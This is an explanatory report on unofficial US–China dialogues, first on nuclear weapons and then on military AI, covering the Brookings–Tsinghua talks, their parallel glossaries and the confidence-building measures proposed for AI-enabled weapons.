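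Nobody from the Second Artillery, the force that handled China's nuclear missiles and is now called the Rocket Force, attended the first few rounds. From the late 2000s its representatives sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, according to Santoro and Gromoll. Later they moved to the main table and presented papers on strategy and operations. The first representatives were retired officers, and serving officers came later. Americans had almost no other way to hear from these officers.

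### Years spent on vocabulary

The participants took four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms, including "deterrence". To the Chinese participants, the word suggested blackmail, or using threats to make someone act against their will, so an American who spoke of strengthening deterrence alarmed them. They preferred to describe China's arsenal as a way to make other countries' nuclear threats ineffective.

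"Strategic stability" caused more difficulty because the two sides meant different things by it. The Americans used it for a situation in which neither side expects to gain by using nuclear weapons in a crisis and neither feels driven into an expensive arms race. The Chinese applied it to the whole relationship, including the distribution of power in the world, so they suspected that Americans who sought stability wanted to stop China's rise. Americans also judged "parity" by counting weapons, while the Chinese military's official dictionary defined it as a condition in which both sides are vulnerable. By that definition, a country with a few hundred warheads can be at parity with one that has thousands.

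The academy talks produced an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, which CISAC and its Chinese counterpart published in Washington and Beijing in 2008. China later led the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in compiling their own nuclear glossary. Santoro mentions both projects but does not claim that the unofficial one led to the official one.

A shared vocabulary didn't settle the main dispute. Chinese participants asked at almost every session whether the United States accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning that it could not escape Chinese nuclear retaliation and would not try to. American participants readily called mutual vulnerability a fact, but said that no president could admit it to Congress or to allies such as Japan. The two sides never agreed on a definition of strategic stability. Chinese experts were becoming more receptive to the American definition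 just as the first Trump administration stopped using the term.

### What each side learned

The exchange most relevant to escalation was about satellites. Some Chinese participants reasoned that because US forces depend on satellites even in a conventional war, destroying them quickly would force the United States to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might, in some circumstances, warrant a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the Chinese seemed incredulous. China could have started a nuclear war by taking a step it expected to end the fighting. The conversation exposed this misreading, but neither published assessment shows whether Chinese planners changed anything afterwards.

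The two sides also saw Taiwan differently. Each expected the other to face the choice to escalate. Each also believed that it cared more about the outcome, which would make its own threats more credible.

American participants heard about decisions that China had not published. In 2008 Chinese colleagues told them that, after a high-level review, party leaders had kept China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and had decided to improve the force's quality before increasing its size. The Americans also learned that if China were attacked, it expected to retaliate against cities with all its remaining weapons, because it might lose any it held back. Yao recalls that Hu Side, a leading nuclear weapons scientist, gave a substantial briefing on the arsenal's modernisation.

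The Chinese participants came to understand American policy better. Most came to see that the US refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first did not mean that it planned to do so. They also studied how American and Russian inspectors verify arms treaties, and suggested that Chinese observers attend mock inspections. Beijing declined Washington's offer of an official technical briefing on THAAD, a missile defence system the US planned to deploy in South Korea, but Chinese participants then accepted a briefing within the dialogue and asked detailed questions. They still didn't believe that the system posed no threat to China.

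Better information did not always make either side safer. The Americans said they worried about China keeping nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, because an attack on one could hit the other. They were told that their worry made China more confident in the practice.

The participants disagree about how much they discussed AI. Yao lists it among the emerging technologies on the agenda after 2009. Li Bin, of Tsinghua University, writes in the same volume that missile defence came up often but AI and other new technologies received little or no attention.

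### Why official talks did not follow

Chinese leaders agreed in principle to official nuclear talks more than once, most clearly at a 2006 summit between Presidents Bush and Hu, but no sustained dialogue followed. Prospects looked better after Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013. Many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing still refused. Roberts later concluded that the Communist Party had rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its own experts.

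The Chinese participants gave several reasons for not yet holding official talks. Beijing expected American officials to press for details of its forces, which it considered safer to keep secret. It saw little sense in discussing stability when the arsenals were so unequal. It also feared that nuclear weapons would dominate relations with Washington as they had dominated US–Soviet relations. The participants said official talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe" but never explained what those conditions were.

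Washington tried to use the unofficial talks as leverage. It insisted on official channels for its detailed briefing on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy. After China declined the briefing, American officials warned that they might stop supporting the unofficial talks. The threat was weak because the talks were Washington's best source on Chinese nuclear thinking.

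Accounts differ on why the programme ended. Santoro and Gromoll stress that China refused official talks, failed to host meetings in Beijing in 2018 and 2019, and sent less senior delegations over time. Yao writes that the Chinese postponed the 2018 meeting because the United States had imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's arms development department and its head. She adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that several were harassed at American airports. The US sponsor gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule, then ended the programme. Roberts writes that the sponsor also wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners, and that American officials felt they had to carry out their threat.

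The threat did not work. Washington gave up the unofficial talks and got no official ones in return, although the unofficial talks had already become less useful as senior officers stopped attending. American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks the following July over US arms sales to Taiwan. The two assessments both date from 2020, so neither can be used to judge whether the earlier dialogue helped bring about the 2023 round.

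### Two assessments of the same dialogue

Santoro and Gromoll call the dialogue a mixed success, while Roberts calls it a success that exceeded expectations. They describe much the same events but judge them by different standards. Santoro and Gromoll saw preparing the way for official talks as an essential goal from the start. Roberts recalls that nobody set clear objectives at first and that the main aim was to find out what was possible. At a workshop in 2020, Chinese experts complained that an unrealistic American hope for official talks had got in the way of a useful unofficial process.

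Both assessments come from insiders. Roberts took part in most of the meetings, and the Pentagon agency that funded the dialogue also sponsored Santoro and Gromoll's research. Both still include some criticism. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who contributed to Roberts's volume, regrets that American and Chinese experts did no joint study of missile defence after briefing each other on it. Such a study might have shown whether they disagreed about the technology or only about each other's intentions.

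Missile defence is also the best example of a lesson that officials ignored. American officials assured China that US defences could not stop a large nuclear attack. Chinese experts explained that China was worried about a much smaller one, because it planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate with whatever survived. That might be only a few missiles, which US defences might stop. American officials kept repeating the assurance, and Roberts concludes that US policy did not adapt to what American participants had learned.

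People may have carried some ideas from the dialogue into government. Roberts ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, and the Obama administration's 2010 review emphasised strategic stability with China. He writes that the dialogue informed American policy and helped new officials learn the subject quickly, but he doesn't identify a decision that would have gone differently without it.

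China's later build-up is a harder test of what the Americans learned. Chinese participants had insisted that China would not try to match the US arsenal, but they had also warned that US missile defences and conventional weapons could force it to enlarge its own, and that it could afford to. In 2021 analysts reported more than 100 new missile silos in China's western desert. An American who had attended every meeting would have heard evidence for both restraint and expansion, and could not have been sure which to expect.

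### Unofficial nuclear talks since 2024

The Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that had organised much of the earlier dialogue, revived unofficial nuclear talks with a meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. The American participants asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Santoro, who organised the meeting, told Reuters that the Chinese participants were convinced China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using them. This answer was reassuring, but it assumed that China would not be losing, and it came from scholars and former officers who could not speak for the military.

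In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Harvard University's Project on Managing the Atom held a week of Track 2 talks with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The Chinese participants' position had shifted since the earlier dialogue. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that they said the existing arsenal was now seen in China as too small for minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, would put interceptors in space that could destroy satellites. American participants conceded that the system could be destabilising but doubted that it would be operational before President Trump left office.

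The participants suggested advance notice of missile launches, talks on managing incidents at sea and in space, and discussions about the responsible use of new technologies. After returning home, the American delegation briefed the State Department offices responsible for strategic stability and for China policy. The group had also hoped that Trump and Xi would discuss nuclear issues when they met, but the leaders' talks that October focused on economics.

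In 2026 these contacts continue through separate meetings, such as the nuclear security dialogue held near Beijing in July. They keep experts in touch, but none is known to have the regular meetings and broad participation by serving officers that made the earlier dialogue valuable.

### When ideas reached governments

Several conditions were present in the strongest case for influence, the ABM Treaty. Some of the scientists had access to decision-makers, and the same people kept meeting for years. The Americans based their argument on engineering and cost, so Soviet scientists could test it without having to trust them. Both governments had their own reasons to want limits, and official negotiations, where they could agree on them, began in 1969. In the United States, suburban protest gave critics of missile defence an audience in Congress.

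The US–China dialogue had some of these advantages. Its members knew senior officials, met for 15 years and built a shared vocabulary, but this was not enough to bring about official talks. Beijing saw more risk than benefit in such talks. In addition, China mainly wanted the United States to admit that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. That was a political concession, so calculations could not settle it.

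Two cases cannot show which of these conditions an idea needs, because they differ in too many ways, including the balance of forces, the countries' political systems and the issue. Writers also study Pugwash partly because a treaty followed, while many meetings that produced no results have left little record. The talks were also private, so the people best placed to judge their influence are usually those who took part.

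## Unofficial US–China dialogues on military AI

The main US–China nuclear dialogue held its last meeting in 2019. In October of that year, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which is still running. American and Chinese experts have since discussed AI in several other settings. Some of these meetings concern weapons and military decisions, while others concern AI safety in general, such as whether people could lose control of very capable systems.

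| Dialogue | Began | Organisers | Participants | Main subject | Known meetings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | October 2019 | Brookings and CISS | Scholars, former officials, retired officers | Military AI and escalation; more recently also loss of control and misuse by non-state groups | 14 by June 2026 | Parallel glossaries, a paper with replies, short reports |
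| Thailand series | AI on the agenda from about 2018 | Not disclosed | Former officials, retired officers, other experts | Autonomous weapons, testing, accidents | Number not disclosed; one in Thailand in May 2024 | None under its own name |
| Geneva company meetings | July 2023 | Shaikh Group | Staff of three Western AI companies; Chinese academics and state-backed institutes | AI safety in general | Two in 2023 | None known |
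| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Safe AI Forum | Computer scientists and governance experts | AI safety in general | At least four | Joint statements |

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on AI governance at its World Peace Forum. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalls in a public discussion among participants that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about starting a dialogue (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Chris Meserole, who helped to launch it from the American side, says talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals at the time. He feared that each government would see the other investing in military AI, know little about the purpose, and invest more in response. The founders chose a two-country format because they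 believed nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and then spread, and they hoped AI norms would do the same.

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three day-long meetings in the first 15 months of the dialogue, the first in Beijing. John Allen, a retired general, was then president of Brookings. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks, which moved online during the pandemic and later to third countries.

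*The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a 2024 interim report from Tsinghua CISS, names 17 members of the Chinese team. Most study international relations or security. Two are retired senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University, and one directs a human–computer interaction laboratory. A few other members asked CISS not to name them. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, heads the American delegation.

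Meserole says the group published nothing about itself for the first few years, though Fu and Allen's article appeared after little more than a year. He credits the privacy, and the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings, with building trust. By the time the pandemic forced the group online, most members already knew one another.

### Memos and games

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos setting out how it understood a topic. Meserole considers the memos on AI's failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong, the most valuable. If American planners think China does not know about these faults, they will expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and may test their own systems less thoroughly to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States. An accurate memo about the faults weakens this reasoning, but it shows only that the experts who wrote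 it understand the problem. A general who buys the systems may not.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the group's scenarios. She began with short hypothetical cases involving AI and nuclear use, to get people away from prepared remarks. She wrote them so that players could not tell which country was China and which was the United States, because neither country wants an accident and either could cause one. The group later played full games in person, in which Americans and Chinese on the same team faced an AI error that escalated a conventional war.

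The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each side feared most. The games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who specialises in cybersecurity, says that players kept returning to the need for human control of the AI, because none of them knew how a conflict would develop without it. He says that in talks on cyberspace, governments agreed on norms that nobody could verify and then accused one another of breaking them. He therefore thinks that AI talks should pay more attention to technical safety.

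### Two glossaries instead of one

The participants soon found that they did not share definitions of basic terms. According to Tsinghua CISS, by February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the American team 42, and the two teams had jointly interpreted 25. Xiao says they were encouraged by the nuclear glossary that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had completed in 2022 after ten years of work.

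The result was two parallel glossaries, one by each team. Brookings released its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. It draws on US government publications where it can but has no official status. The Chinese team published its own series. Dong Ting of CISS says that in discussing "meaningful human control" the working group wanted both to find a common definition and to understand how each country's technology and security culture led it to a different one.

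The American glossary sets three conditions for meaningful human control over a weapon. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision to use it, must know enough about the target, weapon and circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful, and must be trained to use the weapon, which engineers must have properly tested. In the invented crisis at sea, the watch officer consciously decided to send the uncrewed vessel, but trusted a false label and so had too little information. Under this definition, a state cannot establish meaningful human control just by showing that somebody pressed a button.

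The glossary calls escalation unintentional when a state does something that another participant considers a significant step up, and the first state did not intend or foresee this. State B's decision to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons could qualify. State B may only have wanted to protect them, but state A's software flagged the move as possible launch preparation.

The American glossary also defines "strategic stability", a term that had divided participants in the earlier nuclear dialogue, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This covers conventional as well as nuclear war but omits the arms race, which Americans in the nuclear talks had included in their definition.

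Parallel glossaries help officials who have read them understand what the other side means, which is useful in a crisis. They are less useful to negotiators, who need one definition that both governments accept. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, explains that the dialogue's teams chose parallel glossaries because they wanted to compare their governments' definitions rather than settle for the lowest common denominator.

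The teams also disagreed about how AI would develop. Several Chinese participants doubted that current methods would soon lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking across most tasks. Lu thought they never would, while Xiao said that Chinese experts were divided. Schneider argued that leaders' beliefs about AI systems affect the risk of war more than the systems' actual capabilities do. A government that thinks its AI has reached human level may let it make strategic decisions, even if that belief is wrong.

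### A paper with three replies

Readers can check little of what the participants say about their private meetings, so their joint publications are better evidence of what they can discuss. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes a way to decide which AI dangers governments should tackle first. Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, reply in the same publication.

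Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis at sea is initiated by a technical failure, the mislabeling of the fishing boat. The uncrewed vessel's collision is the action, and the boat's sinking is the effect. State B responds by sending a patrol aircraft that locks its radar on the destroyer. If the responding forces also use AI, each response creates another chance of failure.

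Sisson then compares three ways to rank the possible causes of such crises. Governments could multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability. They could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, though they would miss the others. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment, which means guessing how fast the technology will develop. Sisson finds no reason to trust one method more than the others. Sun suggests starting with mature systems while monitoring new ones, because an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

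Kahl accepts the framework but thinks any agreement based on it would be hard to verify. Outsiders can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and some AI software, such as cyberattack tools, will be on both civilian and military networks. Inspectors would need close access to check, which could expose secrets. He still lists several measures he thinks are worth exploring, including notification of exercises and standard procedures for reporting accidents.

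Sun questions what governments mean when they claim human control. In many systems the person only gives formal approval and has little opportunity to intervene, so Sun wants states to show that the control is real. He also argues that the United States and China often cannot separate nuclear from conventional forces, because the same missiles, bombers and satellite links can serve both.

Xiao spends much of her reply on the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. She cites US export controls and American language about "winning the AI race", which China sees as attempts to hold back its development. The paper shows the value of the dialogue, since the authors can work on the same model of a crisis, but also its limits, since they disagree on why trust is so low and which danger to tackle first.

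### Seven years of uneven progress

In the July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, Hass of Brookings says that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly become more productive. Edelman thinks the talks have survived because of mutual interest, since neither government trusts the other. In January 2025, Xiao thought that the dialogue had met its original aims of communication and understanding, but that political tension had limited its progress and new sanctions had made the meetings harder.

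The glossaries followed a similar pattern. Almost five years passed between the first meeting and the first American edition, but the next nine terms took less than seven months. Each team defined these terms, all related to AI risk, at the 12th round in Munich in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The agenda has also changed. At the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and played through scenarios involving non-state groups and inconsistent AI behaviour. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they also discussed AI and nuclear weapons. More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV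 Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the main topics there were loss of control, tiers of risk and misuse by non-state groups, with some discussion of nuclear and biological security.

These newer topics overlap with the work of general AI safety dialogues. They reflect changes in what AI can do, and Edelman says that both countries worry about criminals or terrorists using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They may also be easier to discuss than a crisis over Taiwan, because the main threat comes from a third party rather than from the other country.

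Sun argues for caution in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of papers by the Chinese team. On military matters, he advises the two governments to build on their existing principles and not to rush into substantive dialogue. He sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI. He would leave some harder questions, such as which non-nuclear strategic weapons should remain under human control, to Track 2 experts. If governments follow this advice, unofficial talks may be the only place where Americans and Chinese discuss military AI in any detail.

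### The Thailand meeting

In May 2024, around the time of the first official US–China talks on AI in Geneva, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand as part of a Track 2 dialogue series. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* relies mainly on the accounts of two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously. The series began discussing AI in about 2018, before the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue started, and deals directly with military accidents and escalation.

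When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalls that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. For example, a word the Americans translated as "system" could be closer to "platform" for the Chinese. The group then moved on to the testing of military AI, and in Thailand the American side hoped to finish a set of proposed standards. Its next subject was the use of generative AI to develop chemical or biological weapons.

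In one exercise, participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused a "Blue-Land" weapon to kill a "Green-Land" pilot. They quickly agreed that nobody would believe this explanation if relations were tense. To be believed, a state would already need to have safety standards and some openness about its systems. The anonymous official says the exercise convinced the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they had to go into detail.

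Other conversations went badly. The former official recalls that when the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected that this left a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether that would mean one dead American.

DefenseScoop does not name the organiser, but the series resembles a two-year consultation in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, brought together academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America. That consultation produced the *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a draft intended to make accidental use and escalation less likely. The participants and subject match, but neither account says that the two are the same process.

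### Companies and scientists

In July and October 2023, staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes the meetings as a secret diplomatic channel that governments knew about. The word "companies" in that title does not fit the Chinese participants, who came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

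The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, arranged the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that the main aim was to highlight the risks, weaknesses and opportunities of widely used AI models. One participant expected later talks to cover technical ways of making AI systems respect each society's laws and culture, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), which draws on the same Financial Times report. These topics concern general AI safety, and nothing published about the meetings mentions a military crisis.

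The International Dialogues on AI Safety also deal with general risks. Leading computer scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, first met in Britain in October 2023. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they published a list of red lines for AI development. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Guest and Williams note that the signatories included some people from companies, which is unusual because few leaders of Chinese AI companies have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk. Further meetings followed in Venice and Shanghai. The red lines could prevent some of the accidents that start a crisis, but they give commanders no guidance for handling one.

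Other unofficial talks touch on AI but do not focus on war. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts (Singer, 2026). A separate dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth meeting in October 2025, with semiconductors on the agenda, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

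### No documented Track 1.5 dialogue

No public record shows serving officials taking part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on military AI. The organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua series call it Track 2 and name scholars, former officials and retired officers as members. DefenseScoop describes the Thailand series in the same way. Serving officials did take part in the later years of the nuclear dialogue.

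The unnamed members of the Tsinghua team could include serving officials, though people have other reasons to avoid publicity. The former American official also calls the man who proposed the 75 per cent safety level "a Chinese official", but DefenseScoop uses "officials" for retired Americans too, so this is weak evidence that he was still in office.

A semi-official dialogue may exist elsewhere. Guest and Williams cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, with "Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI" in its title. The survey covers Chinese talks with Western countries in general, so its title alone does not establish that any US–China meeting was Track 1.5. The Chinese and European experts who met in 2024 and 2025 recommended inviting observers from defence and foreign policy institutions to future rounds. CISS also does research for China's foreign ministry, so ideas can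 reach officials who do not attend.

### Did the talks prepare the 2024 leaders' statement?

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later Kahl said at the Brookings event that the members of the unofficial dialogue had agreed on this principle and were proud to see the leaders endorse it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further, saying that the progress came from the publication of a common glossary.

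Forrest's explanation is hard to accept. The American glossary came out less than three months before the Lima meeting and has no entry on nuclear launch decisions. Its definition of human control concerns weapons in general.

Kahl's claim has better support, because Brookings reported the idea before the leaders adopted it. In its April 2024 article, Brookings described a common understanding that humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But Tsinghua CISS did not mention nuclear weapons in its interim report, published the same month, which had sections on risks, terminology, scenarios and governance. The Chinese institute may have avoided a subject on which Beijing had not yet made a public commitment. The Americans may also have thought the agreement was firmer than their Chinese colleagues did.

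The principle was not new to Washington either. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, so American officials did not need scholars to suggest the idea. China's agreement at Lima was new. The dialogue could have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the idea, or by giving those experts a formula to recommend in Beijing. The published accounts do not identify a memo that reached a negotiator, or an official who acted on one.

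Participants in other talks also claim influence. One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been a main result of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2 dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. An article in China-US Focus says that unofficial talks laid "an important foundation" for official ones. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), by contrast, attributes the official Geneva meeting to the two leaders' agreement at that summit. These accounts can all be true, since a government has little reason to credit outsiders for its own policy.

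This evidence suggests that participants in the dialogue arrived at the principle before the leaders did, and that some of them could convey it to the leaders. Whether the dialogue made the leaders' agreement more likely is unproven. The agreement's influence on the dialogue is easier to document. A year after Lima, the experts in Dubai used the agreement as the starting point for their session on AI and nuclear weapons.

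### The objections

Many officials suspect that such meetings are talk for its own sake. Edelman replies that nobody in the dialogue wants that, and that outsiders can offer ideas even though they will never have as much access as diplomats. Meserole says that the early memos helped counter people who wanted to rush military AI into service. Neither identifies a weapon that a military delayed or a rule that it changed. Schneider conceded in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable documents from China. After more than five years, the talks had made modest progress toward one of their basic aims, a better understanding of how each side makes decisions about AI.

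Critics also worry that Americans will give away technical knowledge. Guest and Williams identify this risk and a second one, that participants will reveal what their country's systems can and cannot do. For example, a participant who mentions that their country's AI systems are easy to disrupt tells the rival where to attack. Talks about testing, like those in Thailand, are especially difficult because learning to test AI properly also makes a military's weapons more reliable.

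The anonymous official who took part in the Thailand talks assumes that somebody at every meeting is gathering intelligence. He doesn't mind, because the Americans want their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report may get it there faster. That reasoning covers only what the Americans intend to share, and participants could still disclose something by accident. To limit that risk, they can describe how a testing process works without sharing code or results from a particular weapon.

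The lack of serving officers is harder to answer. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that China's military does not want to talk about AI. If so, the problem goes beyond who attends any one meeting. Schneider admits that nobody in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can speak for either country's armed forces. Xiao responds that researchers should go ahead while governments are not ready, so that there is something to build on later. That is a good reason to hold the meetings, but American planners would still not know what the People's Liberation Army would do if its software failed.

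Former officials can make up for part of this. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and new technology, and it planned to brief them again afterwards. One participant described debriefing old colleagues less formally, over a beer. He could only hope the Chinese participants did the same.

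## Confidence-building measures proposed for military AI

Many of the proposals from these unofficial talks are confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications or exchanges of information that lower the risk of one country misreading another's actions. For example, if a navy announces in advance when and where it will fire missiles, radar operators in a neighboring country will recognize the missiles when they appear. Unlike arms control treaties, these measures do not limit weapons.

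Confidence-building measures became prominent after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships and provided for regular consultations. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks for equivalents for AI. It discusses more than a dozen ideas and the drawbacks of each, and offers them for study without endorsing any.

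Older measures have a mixed record. Agreements between India and China did not prevent fighting on their Himalayan border in 2020, although Horowitz and Scharre think rules against firearms probably reduced deaths. The United States and China have had an agreement on military maritime consultation since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, but incidents have continued. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the 1998 agreement, though one that sets a lower standard than preventing incidents. They think the two countries can keep talking about shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value.

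### Why software is a hard case

Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a drone is running. An inspector with access to the code would still have to run it in realistic conditions to learn how it behaves, and the next update could change that behaviour.

Secrecy adds to the problem because information that would reassure a rival could also help it win a war. For example, a navy might want to prove that its software rarely mistakes fishing boats for warships at night. Its test results would be good evidence, but they would also reveal the weather conditions and distances at which the software fails, which a rival could use to plan an attack. If the navy withholds the results, the rival has only the navy's word. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

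Horowitz and Scharre suggest a partial solution to this problem. Outsiders can watch what an uncrewed ship does, even though they cannot read its code. The proposals below therefore vary widely in how much the other side can check.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who acts | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and exchanges of doctrine | A scheduled meeting or a new national policy | Experts, then defence ministries | Whether published policy matches what officials say |
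| Exchanges on testing | A scheduled meeting or a new type of system | Military testing offices | That a procedure exists on paper |
| Notice of exercises | A planned peacetime exercise with autonomous systems | The military holding the exercise | Date, place and rough number of vehicles |
| Rules of behaviour | An encounter with an uncrewed ship or aircraft | Commanders and operators | Distance, course and who fired first |
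| Markings | Deployment, or a change in how the vehicle operates | The military that owns the vehicle | That the marking is there, but not that it is true |
| Off-limits areas | An approach to an agreed boundary | Mission planners and operators | Whether a vehicle crosses the boundary |
| Off-limits targets | Nothing; the pledge applies at all times | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Very little, unless the target's owner detects an intrusion |

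### Definitions and doctrine

Agreeing on definitions is the least demanding measure. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, who leads the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, proposes that the United States and China draw up a joint list of the ways military AI can fail. They would also define dangerous actions and distinguish intentional disruption of another country's systems from accidental or unauthorised disruption. These definitions matter in a crisis because a ministry may report an "unauthorised" attack, meaning that its software did something nobody had ordered, while the other side thinks an officer has mutinied.

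Fu and Allen report that in the first rounds of those talks, the Chinese participants suggested grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. A government could then state a system's level in a notification. But a single grade can be misleading, because a vessel may steer itself and still need permission to fire, and its operators may be able to change both settings during a mission.

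In an exchange of doctrine, each military explains its rules for using AI. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for example, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Qi, senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. China has published a position paper on military AI that calls for prudence and human control. However, a government can publish a cautious policy and ignore it, perhaps hoping that its rival will slow down. Horowitz and Scharre warn that statements that plainly contradict a state's conduct can discredit the principles they endorse as well as the state.

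### Testing and evaluation

Exchanges on testing are meant to calm the fear that a rival is rushing unsafe systems into service, which also lay behind the early Brookings–Tsinghua memos. Horowitz and Scharre propose that governments publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. They compare this to how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to carry them out while keeping its own private. Kahl similarly suggests exchanging testing principles and documented procedures, "not code", for AI in surveillance, command and weapons.

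The other side could read the procedures but could not tell whether anyone follows them. As in the Thailand talks, the exchange could also make a rival's weapons more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether an adversary's reliable AI is more dangerous than its unreliable AI. The answer probably depends on the system, because a faulty torpedo mostly endangers the navy that fires it, while a faulty early-warning system endangers both countries and so gives each an interest in the other's tests.

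In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS proposes more detailed records, with logs that sort errors by type and effect and regular reports on cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected. These would reveal more than a description of procedures, so a military would be reluctant to share them.

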